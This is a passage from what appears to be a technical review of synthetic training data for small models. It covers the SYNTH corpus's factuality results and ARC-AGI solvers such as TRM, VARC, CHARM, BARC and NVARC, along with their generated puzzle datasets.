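| Baguettotron-350M | 321 million | 200 billion | 65.1% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 600 million | 36 trillion | 65.7% | 31.6% |
| Baguettotron-600M | 594 million | 158 billion | 79.3% | 41.7% |
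| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 5 trillion | 77.4% | 29.5% |

Baguettotron-600M was about as accurate as Phi-4-mini, which is six times as large, and more of its claims could be confirmed. A suitable corpus can therefore make up for a large difference in size when a developer has chosen the facts in advance. But there are limits. Monad made more contradicted claims than supported ones, and it had so few parameters that it could store only a small part of the seed material.

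SYNTH's mixture-of-experts model did worse on subjects outside the seed articles. The team repeated the test on 600 well-developed Wikipedia articles that SYNTH had not used, comparing the model with OLMoE, a web-trained model that also uses about 1 billion parameters per token. SYNTH's model declined to answer for 67% of these subjects, compared with 20% of seed subjects, and the supported share of its checkable claims fell from 82% to 62%. OLMoE declined 7% of the time, and its supported share stayed at 81%. Across the answers they attempted, OLMoE gave about eleven times as many supported facts as SYNTH's model.

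Declining to answer is at least better than inventing an answer, and the deliberately unanswerable queries in the corpus probably encouraged it. The markers in the reasoning traces also give some indication of whether claims are supported. For the mixture-of-experts model, on average 50% of claims were supported when "certain" markers dominated the trace, compared with 41% when "uncertain" ones did. The difference was only four percentage points for Baguettotron-600M, and there was none for Monad.

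### Adding a subject, and reuse by others

A developer can fill a particular gap by adding seeds on that subject. PleIAs did this for telecommunications, generating 460 million tokens from about 93 million tokens of Wikipedia articles and technical standards. Fine-tuning Baguettotron-600M on the generated text raised its score on a telecommunications test from 41.6% to 56.7%. The team didn't report results for a model fine-tuned directly on the standards, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from rewriting them as questions and answers.

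It used a similar method to teach tool calling, in which a model outputs an instruction for another program to carry out. The original model never did this. After training on another 1.5 billion tokens, the model scored 53.1% on a standard test. FunctionGemma, a specialised Google model with 270 million parameters and 6 trillion training tokens, scored 49.2%.

*Nautile-370M* (Chenebaux, 2026) also provides some independent evidence on SYNTH as one part of a mixture. Chenebaux trained a 371-million-parameter model on about 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, then on about 250 billion tokens of SYNTH. He added 4 million documents in SYNTH's format, written by larger models, and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The model averaged 35.7% on eleven tests, compared with 32.4% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 33.3% for LFM2.5-350M, both of which trained on more than twenty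 times as many tokens.

Chenebaux also used a new network design and trained no version without SYNTH, so the corpus's contribution is unknown. Nautile's individual scores are uneven. It solved 33.4% of GSM8K, which he had used for some of the reinforcement learning, but only 2.4% of the harder MATH500. Qwen2.5-0.5B solved 18.8% of MATH500. On a test of following instructions, a skill SYNTH is meant to teach during pretraining, Nautile scored 36.9% and LFM2.5-350M scored 62.4%.

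## Making more examples of known puzzles

Developers of the smallest ARC solvers use no text. They train a network from scratch on the public puzzles, which are few. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2026) counts 1,302 demonstration pairs in the training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. Developers therefore make more examples, either by rotating and recolouring the existing puzzles or by writing programs that produce new examples of each rule.

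### Scores from the public puzzles alone

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which appeared in June 2025, has 27 million parameters. It applies the same small network to its own intermediate results many times, so it does a lot of computing for its size. It scored 40.3% (pass@2) on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 5.0% on those of ARC-AGI-2. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a simplified successor with 7 million parameters, scored 44.6% and 7.8%.

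URM, a later recursive model, has 14 million parameters. Zhao and colleagues ran its developers' code and got 61.8% and 18.2%. Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a smaller version for *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, and it scored 53.3% and 7.5%, so the details of the setup matter a good deal.

A network can reach TRM's level without recursion. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, the developer Vakde describes an ordinary transformer that scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Renting one consumer graphics card for the hour and a half of training cost 67 cents. Vakde's earlier version, described in *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, had 28 million parameters and scored 27.5% for about $2.

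CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, uses even less data. It has no training set and fits a network to each test puzzle separately. Vakde's transformer dropped from 44% to 20% under the same restriction. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025) reports that VARC, an 18-million-parameter network that treats the grids as images, scored 26.4% in a similar test, better than CompressARC. A small network can therefore solve roughly a fifth to a quarter of ARC-AGI-1 from each puzzle's own demonstrations.

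Making the network larger soon stops helping. When Hu and colleagues enlarged VARC from 6 million to 18 million parameters, its full score rose from 44.4% to 54.5%, but a version with 66 million scored only 53.0%, despite fitting the training puzzles better. Zhao and colleagues saw a sharper effect in short runs with a recursive network. They kept the total number of layer applications at 24 and varied the number of distinct layers. The network solved 53.0% of the held-out tests in the training tasks with two distinct layers (6.8 million parameters), but only 36.9% with twelve (40.9 million). When examples are this scarce, extra parameters seem mostly to help a network memorise them.

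### Rotating, reflecting and recolouring

Symmetry augmentation creates new copies of a puzzle by rotating, reflecting or recolouring it. A square can be turned four ways, and each of these can be mirrored, which gives eight orientations. If the background colour stays the same, the other nine colours can be reassigned in 9! = 362,880 ways. Orientation and colour together give 2,903,040 combinations for every puzzle.

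Many of the versions made by recolouring, rotating and reflecting a puzzle look the same, because swapping colours the puzzle doesn't use changes nothing. ARC Prize's two-by-two puzzle, in which a single coloured cell spreads over the whole grid, uses only four colours besides the background. There are 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 3,024 ways to choose those four in order and 8 ways to orient the grid, so the puzzle has 8 × 3,024 = 24,192 distinct versions. HRM and TRM use about 1,000 versions of each puzzle.

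A solver applies the same change to every pair in a puzzle, so each version has a consistent rule, though it may differ from the original rule. For example, if blocks fall to the bottom of the original grid, they slide sideways when the grid is turned 90 degrees. HRM and TRM therefore treat each version as a separate task with its own identifier.

Training on more versions of each puzzle does not always improve a model's score. ARC Prize found that HRM needed only about 300 per puzzle. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck compared 51 versions with 1,001 while keeping total training the same. In the pretraining stage, the larger number lowered VARC's score in all eight comparisons and raised TRM's in five of eight. One likely reason is that the copies contain little new material, since a turned or recoloured demonstration has the same shapes in the same arrangement.

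### Training on the test puzzle, and voting

In test-time training, the solver trains on a test puzzle's demonstrations before it answers. VARC starts with a network already trained on the public training tasks. It gives the new puzzle an identifier with random values, makes 50 transformed copies, and trains on all 51 versions for 100 passes. For a puzzle with three demonstrations, that is 3 × 51 × 100 = 15,300 presentations, which take about 70 seconds on one graphics chip. VARC then answers and returns to the original network for the next puzzle.

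HRM and TRM have no such separate stage. Their developers add the demonstrations from the evaluation tasks, but not the test grids, to the main training set, so the network has trained on examples of every evaluation puzzle before it is tested. When Hu and colleagues trained VARC on all the test puzzles together in its second stage, it scored about 10 points lower than when they trained it on one puzzle at a time. They suspect that the longer training made the network forget what it had learned earlier.

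Both kinds of solver also use voting to choose their answers. Each solver transforms the test input in many ways, predicts an output for each version, reverses the transformations and counts identical grids. The two most common grids become its two attempts. Different versions of the input tend to produce different mistakes, so the correct grid can be chosen without a majority.

With one view and one attempt, VARC solved 35.9% of ARC-AGI-1. Voting over 510 views raised that to 49.8%, and a second attempt raised it to 54.5%. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) found in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* that voting over 1,000 views raised TRM's single-attempt accuracy from 29.25% to 40%. Zhao and colleagues estimate that their standard evaluation, which also combines votes from ten saved stages of training, takes about 10,000 times as much computation as a single prediction.

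### What drives these results

HRM has a slow module and a fast one, a design inspired by the brain. In August 2025, ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* tested whether this design was responsible for HRM's score. On hidden, semi-private tasks, HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2, according to an outside summary, *ARC Prize Team's HRM Analysis*. Those scores are about 8 and 3 points below its public scores, gaps that ARC Prize considers normal.

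HRM's hierarchy contributed little, since a plain transformer of similar size did almost as well. The outer loop, in which HRM repeatedly refines its whole answer, mattered much more, especially during training. ARC Prize also concluded that HRM gained little from training on other puzzles. Most of its performance came from what it had learned about the specific tasks in the evaluation.

Studies of TRM and its relatives mostly agree about the hierarchy. The one result that doesn't fit is from TRM's developer, who merged its two internal states into one, and accuracy on hard Sudoku puzzles fell from 87.4% to 71.9%. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, avoided that loss by averaging the single state over time. Their version beat TRM's published scores by 5.4 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 0.5 on ARC-AGI-2.

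The contribution of the recursion itself is harder to determine. Roye-Azar and colleagues checked TRM's answers after each step and found 38.25% correct after the first and 40.5% at the end. Recursion could still have helped the network learn, and they studied only one trained copy. Shakhvalieva and colleagues trained a non-recursive control, which scored 33.5% on ARC-AGI-1 against 59.5% for their best recursive model. But Vakde's model scored 44% without recursion, which suggests that an ordinary transformer can do noticeably better than this control. The score of Vakde's model fell to 24% when a one-dimensional encoding of cell positions replaced the three-dimensional one, so a poor representation of the grid can lower scores by as much as any of the differences in dispute.

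In an October 2026 study, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck trained VARC and TRM with the same budgets, on one test puzzle at a time and without generated examples.

| Best pass@2 on ARC-AGI-1 | VARC | TRM |
|---|---|---|
| Test-time training only | 35.5% | 19.6% |
| Pretraining on the public training tasks first | 40.0% | 37.5% |

The original training tasks helped VARC only slightly but helped TRM a great deal. The TRM result is hard to reconcile with ARC Prize's finding that HRM learned little from other puzzles. However, HRM was trained on the training and evaluation tasks together, which may have made the training tasks less necessary.

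Extra test-time training helped in every comparison. Presenting each demonstration about twenty times as often typically added 5 or 6 points, but for VARC it raised the time needed to test all 400 tasks from between 12 and 18 hours on an A100 graphics chip to more than 190. The researchers ran each configuration once, so differences of a point or two mean little. They also warn against using the results to rank the two designs, because VARC's network has more than twice as many parameters as the other.

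### The parameters outside the network

TRM's advertised 7 million parameters exclude the lookup table that stores the identifiers. Each version of each puzzle has its own list of 512 numbers, which training adjusts along with the network. For ARC-AGI-1, the table holds about 876,000 of these lists, which account for the 448 million parameters that Zhao and colleagues counted. The network makes up only 1.5% of the combined total. For ARC-AGI-2, the table grows to about 610 million parameters.

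The table is so important because HRM and TRM receive a test grid and an identifier when they answer, but not the demonstrations. As Shakhvalieva and colleagues point out, the demonstrations can affect the answer only through the identifier. Whatever the solver has learned about that puzzle's rule has to be in those 512 numbers or in the network's response to them.

This explains why TRM's accuracy fell from 40% to zero when Roye-Azar and colleagues gave it the wrong identifier for each puzzle, or a blank one. They suggest that the identifier retrieves a stored program for the network to run, though they did not look inside the network to check. A person who saw only the test grid, with no demonstrations, would do just as badly. The result means that TRM can't attempt a new puzzle without further training, but it doesn't mean that TRM had seen the answers.

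Vakde considers TRM's "7M" label misleading and would prefer "7M active". The smaller figure has some merit, since each prediction uses only one row of the table and takes little computation. But judging whether data can replace parameters requires counting all of them, and by that count TRM is larger than most of the language models in SYNTH's comparison.

Zhao and colleagues found that most of the table is unnecessary. It stores unrelated lists for a puzzle and its rotated copy, even though the two have a lot in common. Their replacement computes most of each identifier from three shared parts: one for the puzzle, one for its orientation and one for the assignment of colours. It then adds a small correction from a list of 32 numbers specific to that identifier. This cut the total for ARC-AGI-1 from 462 million parameters to 43 million, of which 14 million are in the network. They call the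 complete solver CHARM.

### A program for every puzzle

Re-ARC, which Michael Hodel published in 2024, creates new examples rather than just transforming existing ones. It has hand-written programs for the 400 training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. For each task, a generator picks a random input that fits the rule and constructs the matching output, and a verifier checks that the pair is correct.

Suppose a puzzle's rule is to keep the largest shape and erase the others. Every rotated or recoloured copy of a demonstration with three shapes has the same three. A generator can instead draw five shapes of other sizes in new places, or two that are nearly equal in size. A network that has learned a shortcut, such as keeping whichever shape is nearest the centre, will get some of these new examples wrong, and training on them will push it away from the shortcut.

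Developers typically take 1,000 new pairs per task from Re-ARC, which gives about 400,000 in all. Every pair follows a rule from the public training set. Re-ARC includes no programs for the evaluation tasks, so the pairs can't give the network direct examples of a rule that appears only in the evaluation.

Hu and colleagues used Re-ARC to train VARC. It scored 26.4% without any training before the test puzzle and 54.5% with the full training set, a gain of 28 points. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck ran nearly the same comparison without Re-ARC. With the same test-time budget and the same number of pretraining presentations (40 million), pretraining raised VARC's score from 26.1% to 34.9%, a gain of 9 points. The generated examples therefore probably account for nearly 20 of the 28 points, although the two papers also used different numbers of symmetry copies in pretraining. Without Re-ARC,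 VARC never scored above 40%, even with twenty times as much test-time training.

### Re-ARC2

Re-ARC already covered 391 of ARC-AGI-2's 1,000 training tasks. For the other 609, Zhao and colleagues had OpenAI's coding agent Codex write the programs.

The agent studied a task's official examples, worked out the rule, and wrote a verifier and a generator. The verifier had to reproduce every official output exactly. The generator had to produce 1,000 different pairs that all passed the verifier, or fewer if the puzzle didn't allow that many. Finally, the agent compared pictures of the new examples with the official ones and revised its programs if anything looked wrong.

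These checks can miss a misreading of the rule, because the agent wrote both programs from the same understanding of it. In the two-by-two puzzle, a verifier that fills the grid only when the mark is in the left column would reproduce all three demonstrations and fail only on the test pair. If a misreading fit every official pair, the generator would produce a thousand wrong examples and the verifier would accept them.

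People therefore inspected the results and found 19 tasks that needed correcting. Most had minor faults, such as too little variety or the wrong amount of noise, and the agent had got the rule wrong in only two. Claude Opus 5, a model from a different company, then worked out each rule independently and compared it with the programs. Of the 22 tasks it flagged, review showed that seven had real faults in the generated data, six were false alarms, and nine were flagged because of errors in ARC's official examples.

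The same audit flagged 27 of the 400 hand-written Re-ARC tasks (6.8%), compared with 3.6% for Re-ARC2. That is a good result for the coding agent, though people had already corrected its programs once before the audit. An earlier Claude model made considerably more mistakes when the team tried using it to write the programs.

Producing Re-ARC2 required a model far larger than CHARM. The larger model had to infer 609 rules from a few examples each, though it didn't solve any evaluation puzzles for CHARM.

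### What generated examples added to CHARM

Zhao and colleagues trained CHARM with and without generated examples, using the same network and the same number of training steps. Most of the scores below are averages over three or four runs, but those in the bottom row come from single runs.

| Where the identifiers come from | Total parameters (ARC-AGI-1) | ARC-AGI-1, public only | ARC-AGI-1, with Re-ARC | ARC-AGI-2, public only | ARC-AGI-2, with Re-ARC2 |
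|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | 462 million | 60.0% | 78.5% | 15.4% | 28.2% |
| Shared parts and small corrections | 43 million | 62.7% | 80.7% | 18.6% | 37.2% |
| The same, with adjustable corrections | 44 million | 64.9% | 80.0% | 17.7% | 35.9% |
| Shared parts only | 15 million | 51.5% | 79.3% | – | – |

Zhao and colleagues' main comparison uses the best compact version in each condition. Generated examples raised the score from 64.9% to 80.7% on ARC-AGI-1 and doubled it from 18.6% to 37.2% on ARC-AGI-2. The two ARC-AGI-1 scores come from slightly different designs. With the design held fixed, the gain on ARC-AGI-1 is 15 or 18 points, depending on the design, and both are much larger than the gain from changing the table.

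The bottom row is the most relevant to whether data can replace size. Without generated examples, removing the private lists lowered the score by 8.5 points compared with the full table. With generated examples, the 15-million-parameter version did as well as the 462-million-parameter one, and it beat the larger version without generated examples by 19 points. Better data therefore replaced hundreds of millions of parameters here, but those parameters stored facts about individual puzzles. The network that does the computing had 14 million parameters in every row, so the experiment doesn't show whether generated examples would allow a smaller network.

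The extra examples helped the correct answer win the vote, and they also helped the compact model produce that answer for more tasks. On ARC-AGI-2, the share of tasks with the correct answer among its top 1,000 guesses rose from 31% to 54%. For a sizeable group of tasks, then, the solver now produces the right grid but ranks it too low.

Zhao and colleagues also trained on ARC-AGI-2 with only the older Re-ARC examples. The score rose from 18.6% to 28.5%, about half the gain from Re-ARC2. Re-ARC contains programs for 391 of ARC-AGI-2's own training tasks, so this gain probably comes from covering two-fifths of the training set, although the paper describes the experiment as a test of transfer between benchmarks. The evaluation tasks were new in both cases, so examples of known rules did help the network with other rules.

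CHARM got most of the benefit with only ten symmetry versions of the generated examples for each puzzle. It scored 36.0% on ARC-AGI-2 and 76.4% on ARC-AGI-1 with ten versions, compared with 37.2% and 80.7% with a hundred.

The evaluation demonstrations become a tiny share of the training set once there are hundreds of thousands of generated pairs, so the team tried showing them more often. Showing them twice per pass left the ARC-AGI-1 score almost unchanged at 79.5%. Showing them five times lowered it to 74.8%, and a hundred times lowered it to 55.4%. These are single runs, but the trend is clear, and it resembles the harm from repeating a small set of good web text.

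With longer training, CHARM reached 84.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 46.7% on ARC-AGI-2. Both are pass@2 scores on public evaluation tasks, and a score on hidden tasks might well be lower, as HRM's was.

### Puzzles that arrive after training

CHARM, like HRM and TRM, trained on the evaluation tasks' demonstrations. It never trained on the test outputs, and ARC Prize's analysis of HRM concluded that training on the demonstrations does not imply a data leak. The demonstrations are provided for the solver to use. But a solver that has trained on a puzzle for hundreds of thousands of steps, along with its other training data, is in a different position from one that sees the puzzle for the first time.

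Zhao and colleagues tested the second situation too. They took versions of CHARM trained on ARC-AGI-1 and gave them 114 public evaluation puzzles from ARC-AGI-2 that were not in that training set. Before any adaptation, the models solved none of them. The team then froze the network and trained only new identifiers on each puzzle's demonstrations for 1,000 steps. The compact design solved 12.2% and the full table 4.5%. When the team instead retrained the entire network separately for each puzzle, the compact design solved 15.2% and the full table 15.9%.

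These scores can't be compared directly with 46.7%, because the models had not trained on ARC-AGI-2's own training tasks or on Re-ARC2. Still, the gap is a reason not to treat 46.7% as CHARM's chance of solving a new puzzle of that difficulty soon after seeing it.

Vakde objects to all generated examples and would ban them from both versions of ARC, arguing that a network can learn anything from enough data and that the benchmark is now most useful as a test of sample efficiency. This objection is close to Chollet's complaint about buying skill, and it matters less to a developer who just wants a small solver that works.

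Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows how narrow the learned skill can be. They made up 1,500 grid-updating rules in the style of Conway's Game of Life and generated 500 training examples of each. Each rule appeared with only one number of updates (one, two, four or eight). The best model solved 58.9% of new grids with the same rule and number of updates. With the same rules but a different number of updates, and no examples of the new combination, the best design solved 3.7% and the full table solved none.

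## Inventing new puzzle rules

Re-ARC and Re-ARC2 supply new examples of rules that people already invented, and the ARC-AGI-2 training set has only 1,000 tasks. A developer who wants more varied rules has to invent them. A new rule may be an old one in different code, or its demonstrations may fit several rules. Even a sound rule may be unlike anything in the hidden tasks.

### Remixing hand-written programs

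Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, used a language model to invent the rules. They first wrote Python programs for 100 of ARC-AGI-1's training tasks. Each seed program contains an English description of the puzzle, a function that turns an input grid into its output, and a function that generates random inputs. Every rule needs its own input function because most random grids would be useless. A rule about filling enclosed areas, for example, needs grids that have enclosed areas.

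To make a new puzzle, a language model reads several seed descriptions and writes one that alters or combines them. If one seed is about cells that fall to the bottom of the grid and another is about closed outlines, the new puzzle might have only closed outlines fall. A search program then finds the seeds whose descriptions are most similar to the new one, and the language model writes both functions for the new puzzle using those seeds as examples. Running the functions produces pairs of input and output grids. The code may not match its description, but the pairs are still consistent with one another because the same program produced them all.

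The team fine-tuned two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on these puzzles. One reads the demonstrations and writes a Python program for the rule, and the other outputs the answer grid directly. The complete system, BARC, uses a program's answer if the program reproduces every demonstration, and otherwise uses the direct answer.

Accuracy rose as the team generated more puzzles but soon levelled off as they wrote more seeds. Li and colleagues suggest that each seed introduces a few concepts, so that after enough seeds there are few important ones left to add. Their scores on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, with two attempts and no test-time training, also depended on which model described the new puzzles:

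| Training puzzles | Program writer | Direct answer | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000, described by GPT-4o-mini | 11.1% | 13.5% | 19.5% |
| 100,000, described by GPT-4 | 18.8% | 15.3% | 26.5% |
| 200,000, described by GPT-4, from 160 seeds | 30.5% | 19.3% | 37.5% |
| 400,000 from mixed sources | 38.0% | 29.1% | – |

GPT-4o-mini wrote the code for both of the 100,000-puzzle sets, so the seven-point difference between their combined scores comes from better ideas for puzzles. The effect of quantity is harder to isolate because the program writer's limit on tries per puzzle also rose, from 2,048 in the table's first two rows to 10,000 in the third and 20,000 in the last. The direct-answer model didn't get extra tries, but its largest training set included 100,000 Re-ARC examples, so its last ten-point gain came partly from known rules.

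With test-time training and voting over transformed copies, BARC reached 56.75% on the public tasks. A reduced version that fit the contest's computing limits scored 36.5% on the public tasks and 19% on the private ones. That 17.5-point gap exceeds the 10 points that ARC Prize considers normal between public and semi-private scores.

Li and colleagues argue that BARC's true training data is the 160 seeds, and that generating 400,000 puzzles from them is just computation. By that count, the method is very sample-efficient, but the count leaves out what GPT-4 learned in its own training, which it needed to remix the seeds.

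### NVARC and the 2025 contest

NVARC, a team of two NVIDIA researchers, used invented puzzles on a larger scale to win the 2025 ARC Prize contest. Entries had twelve hours on four modest graphics chips to solve 240 hidden tasks, which left little time for a language model to reason about each one. NVIDIA describes the strategy as moving complex reasoning offline, into the training data. The team's pipeline broke puzzles into concepts and generated new puzzles in stages, using progressively stronger open-weight models.

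The result was about 103,000 synthetic puzzles. In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, Nguyen and Trinh (2026) report a full training set of 3.26 million samples from 104,539 puzzles, or about 31 transformed versions of each. They describe the set as about 90% synthetic. The rest included Re-ARC and two smaller collections of ARC-like puzzles.

NVARC's main model is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 with its vocabulary cut to 16 tokens, ten of them for colours. In the released version, the model trains on 128 transformed copies of each test puzzle's demonstrations before it answers. A search then uses 16 views of the test input to collect every output grid to which the model assigns a probability above 20%. The solver ranks these candidates by how many views produced them and by the probability the model assigns them in eight further views.

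NVARC scored 24.03% on the private set, the best result of the contest. NVIDIA also reports 27.64% on the contest's public leaderboard.

Neither score measures how much the synthetic puzzles contributed on their own. ARC Prize describes the entry as an ensemble of a test-time-trained model and parts based on the Tiny Recursive Model, and credits the win to test-time adaptation and data augmentation. The ensemble was probably not essential, since Nguyen and Trinh later averaged 28.96% on the semi-private tasks with the released 4-billion-parameter model alone. Test-time training and search mattered much more, since the same model scored 10.42% in a single run without either, with a larger model choosing among the candidates. To measure what the synthetic puzzles added, someone would have to train the same model on public puzzles only and give it the same test-time training.

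### Rules from a grammar

A language model that writes puzzles can produce the same rule twice in different code. It can also produce demonstrations that fit several rules, which is a problem even in real puzzles. About 9% of BARC's programs that reproduced every demonstration of a public evaluation task still gave the wrong test output.

Nguyen and Trinh, at VNU University of Science in Hanoi, found no check for either fault in the descriptions of BARC and NVARC. They built a corpus of 12,000 rules using such checks and no language model. Each rule is a program in a small typed language, where every step accepts one kind of thing and produces another. For instance, a step that outputs an object can only feed a step that takes an object.

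Each of the first 2,000 rules selects an object, transforms its shape and draws the result. There are 50 ways to select, 48 ways to transform and 27 ways to draw, plus a choice of whether cells that touch only at a corner belong to the same object. That gives 50 × 48 × 27 × 2 = 129,600 possible programs. The other 10,000 rules come from seven families, with operations such as comparing objects, repairing a broken symmetry, flooding an area around walls, or counting features and packing the results in a row.

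One rule reads two framed panels, flips both top to bottom, lines up their lower-right corners and marks the cells that are filled in both. Here is a simplified example without the frames and colours:

| Row | Left panel | Right panel | Left, flipped | Right, flipped | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | ■■□ | ■□□ | □□□ | □□□ | □□□ |
| Middle | □■□ | □■■ | □■□ | □■■ | □■□ |
| Bottom | □□□ | □□□ | ■■□ | ■□□ | ■□□ |

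A real input from the corpus also has a palette key, a strip of ten cells along one border that shows which colours stand for the frame, the background, the objects and so on. The colours change from one pair to the next, so a solver has to read the key each time.

### Checking that a rule is new

Two programs can apply the same rule with different code, so comparing their code would not reveal the match. For example, flipping both panels and then comparing them gives the same result as comparing them first and then flipping the answer. Nguyen and Trinh therefore run each candidate program on a fixed set of inputs and compare the recorded outputs and errors, which they call the rule's behavioural signature. Panel rules run on 96 pairs of panels, and most other rules run on 220 grids.

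A candidate rule from the seven newer families enters the corpus only if it works on at least 16 of these inputs and its signature differs from that of every accepted rule in at least three places. It must also differ after rotation and reflection, so a rule that moves objects left doesn't count as new if the corpus already has one that moves them up.

All 89,600 candidate programs had different code, but 35,128 (39%) were rejected because they duplicated another rule's behaviour, usually after rotation or reflection. Others were rejected because they failed on too many inputs or were too similar to an accepted rule, which left 37,102. The check doesn't prove that all the rules are different, because two signatures may differ only in the type of error they record.

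### Checking that the examples identify the rule

Each task has five demonstrations and one test pair. The obvious alternatives to the panel rule differ from it in one step. One alternative marks cells filled in *either* panel. It would mark four cells instead of two in the example above, so that pair rules it out. A rule that lines up the upper-left corners would still give the right output there because both panels are the same size, so the task needs other pairs in which the alignment changes the output.

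The gate for new tasks tests competitors to the true rule: up to eight of the most similar rules in the corpus, plus every program that differs from the true one in a single element. Each competitor must be wrong on at least two of the six pairs. If it were wrong on only one, that might be the test pair, and the competitor would fit all five demonstrations. Every step of the true rule must also affect the output in at least two pairs.

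A task is also rejected if any of twelve simple solvers can solve it with a shortcut, such as copying a demonstration's output, swapping two colours or cropping the input to its non-background area. These solvers solved 15.7% of the tasks from one of Nguyen and Trinh's earlier generators.

About 71% of the rules Nguyen and Trinh tried yielded a task that passed the checks. The corpus has 95,993 tasks, with up to eight per rule. The checks cover only a finite list of competitors, and Nguyen and Trinh didn't test whether people could work out the rules. The released NVARC model solved only 2 of 30 held-out tasks without test-time training and 6 with it.

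### The test on hidden tasks

Nguyen and Trinh continued training the released NVARC model on different data and tested the results on the 120 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2. Their real data consisted of 1,920 task records from the public ARC sets, which cover only 1,147 distinct task identifiers because ARC-AGI-2 reuses many older puzzles. The records include the public evaluation tasks and their answers, so later scores on those tasks are meaningless, but scores on the semi-private tasks are unaffected.

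Two synthetic sources supplemented the 12,000-rule corpus. One, FORGE50, is a catalogue of 591 mechanisms written in Python. The other uses 72 short programs to produce tasks that cover every grid size equally.

| Further training of the released model | Runs | Semi-private score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 28.96% (mean) |
| 1,920 real records | 22 | 31.72% (mean) |
| Real records, then a mixture with 25% FORGE50 | 1 | 29.31% |
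| Real records and all 95,993 corpus tasks | 1 | 28.61% |
| 86% FORGE50, 12% real and 2% hand-made tasks | 1 | 28.47% |
| Real records and 5,580 synthetic tasks | 1 | 28.06% |
| 36,000 size-balanced tasks and 1,090 real ones, partway through | 1 | 27.22% |
| The same, at the end of training | 1 | 26.53% |

Scores from repeated runs of the same setup have a standard deviation of 1.94 points, so most of the six single-run scores are weak evidence on their own. Nguyen and Trinh estimate that two setups tested once each must differ by about 5.4 points for the difference to be meaningful. The 29.31% result, for example, could easily come from an unlucky run of a model as good as the one trained on real tasks.

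The six scores are more convincing together. They average 28.0%, 3.7 points below the mean for real tasks. If the runs vary independently, that gap is about four times its standard error. But the average is not clearly below the released model's 28.96%, so the synthetic tasks seem to have cancelled the benefit of the real ones without doing much further damage.

The simplest explanation would be that the synthetic examples diluted the real tasks. The real-task model trained on each record about 18 times. The model trained on the whole corpus apparently encountered each record only twice, among about 192,000 synthetic examples, so it had much less chance to learn from the real tasks.

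Dilution can't explain the result with 5,580 synthetic tasks. The model trained on that mix saw every real record 16 times, nearly as often as the real-task model did, and still scored 28.06%. Its training also used improved scheduling, with which the real-task model averaged 33.06% over five runs, so the fairer gap is 5.0 points. This is the best evidence that the synthetic tasks themselves hurt performance. But it comes from a single run, and the model trained for about three and a half times as many steps, which could have hurt it in other ways.

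Nguyen and Trinh also tested the model trained on the FORGE50 mixture with 25% synthetic data in repeated runs. They put it on one of the four graphics chips and the real-task model on the other three, with each chip solving its own share of the puzzles. This combination averaged 32.64% over three runs, against 33.06% with the real-task model on all four chips. The difference is far too small to separate from chance, although it is about what one would expect if the synthetic model were two points worse and handled a quarter of the puzzles.

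### Better at its own puzzles

In the run on 36,000 size-balanced tasks, the model learned from synthetic puzzles. Training took almost 48 hours on one consumer graphics card. The model solved 14 of 240 new puzzles from the same 72 programs (5.8%) before training and 148 (61.7%) afterwards. On 30 real evaluation tasks, it went from 9 to 8 correct answers out of 47.

The new puzzles came from programs the model had practised, so it could score highly just by recognising those programs and applying them to other grids. The test detected no transfer of that skill to the real tasks, and the hidden scores of 27.22% and 26.53% are consistent with this.

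This generator was separate from the one used for the 12,000-rule corpus and had far fewer rules. A larger variety of rules might transfer better, but there is no evidence of this in the model trained on the whole corpus.

### Why examples of known rules helped and new rules did not

In contrast to CHARM, Re-ARC2 doubled its score on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2 with examples of known rules. The two projects differ in much more than whether the rules were new, so this comparison doesn't show that new rules are worthless as training data.

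The 12,000-rule corpus looks very different from real puzzles. Nguyen and Trinh measured the differences themselves:

| | Synthetic corpus | ARC-AGI-2 training | ARC-AGI-2 public evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median number of input cells | 750 | 100 | 361 |
| Average colours per input | 6.0 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Output has the same shape as the input | 10.2% | 65.9% | 69.8% |
| Output larger than the input | 0% | 8.6% | 3.4% |
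| All outputs in a task have one shape | 0.2% | 41.3% | 20.0% |
| All inputs in a task have the same main colour | 0% | 74.5% | 46.7% |

Some of these differences come from checks meant to ensure the corpus's quality. The shortcut solvers rule out tasks that simple cropping can solve, but in the real training set, 23.7% of the outputs smaller than their input are crops of it. The requirement for varied output shapes excludes another common kind of puzzle. Real ARC-AGI-2 tasks also combine several interacting rules or apply a rule only when some cue is present, while each corpus task applies one rule with its steps in a fixed order.

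Re-ARC2 avoids most of this mismatch because each of its programs imitates an official puzzle. BARC's seeds also came from official puzzles, and its accuracy rose with the number of invented puzzles. This fits the idea that new rules help when they resemble those in official puzzles.

There is also direct evidence that a model can learn the corpus's peculiarities. Nguyen and Trinh trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write programs with the corpus's code library. After 3,000 training examples, all 120 programs it wrote for real puzzles failed trying to read the palette key, which real puzzles don't have. The grid model may not have had the same problem, and Nguyen and Trinh say they didn't test whether the mismatch caused its results. They also give no such statistics for FORGE50, which did about as badly.

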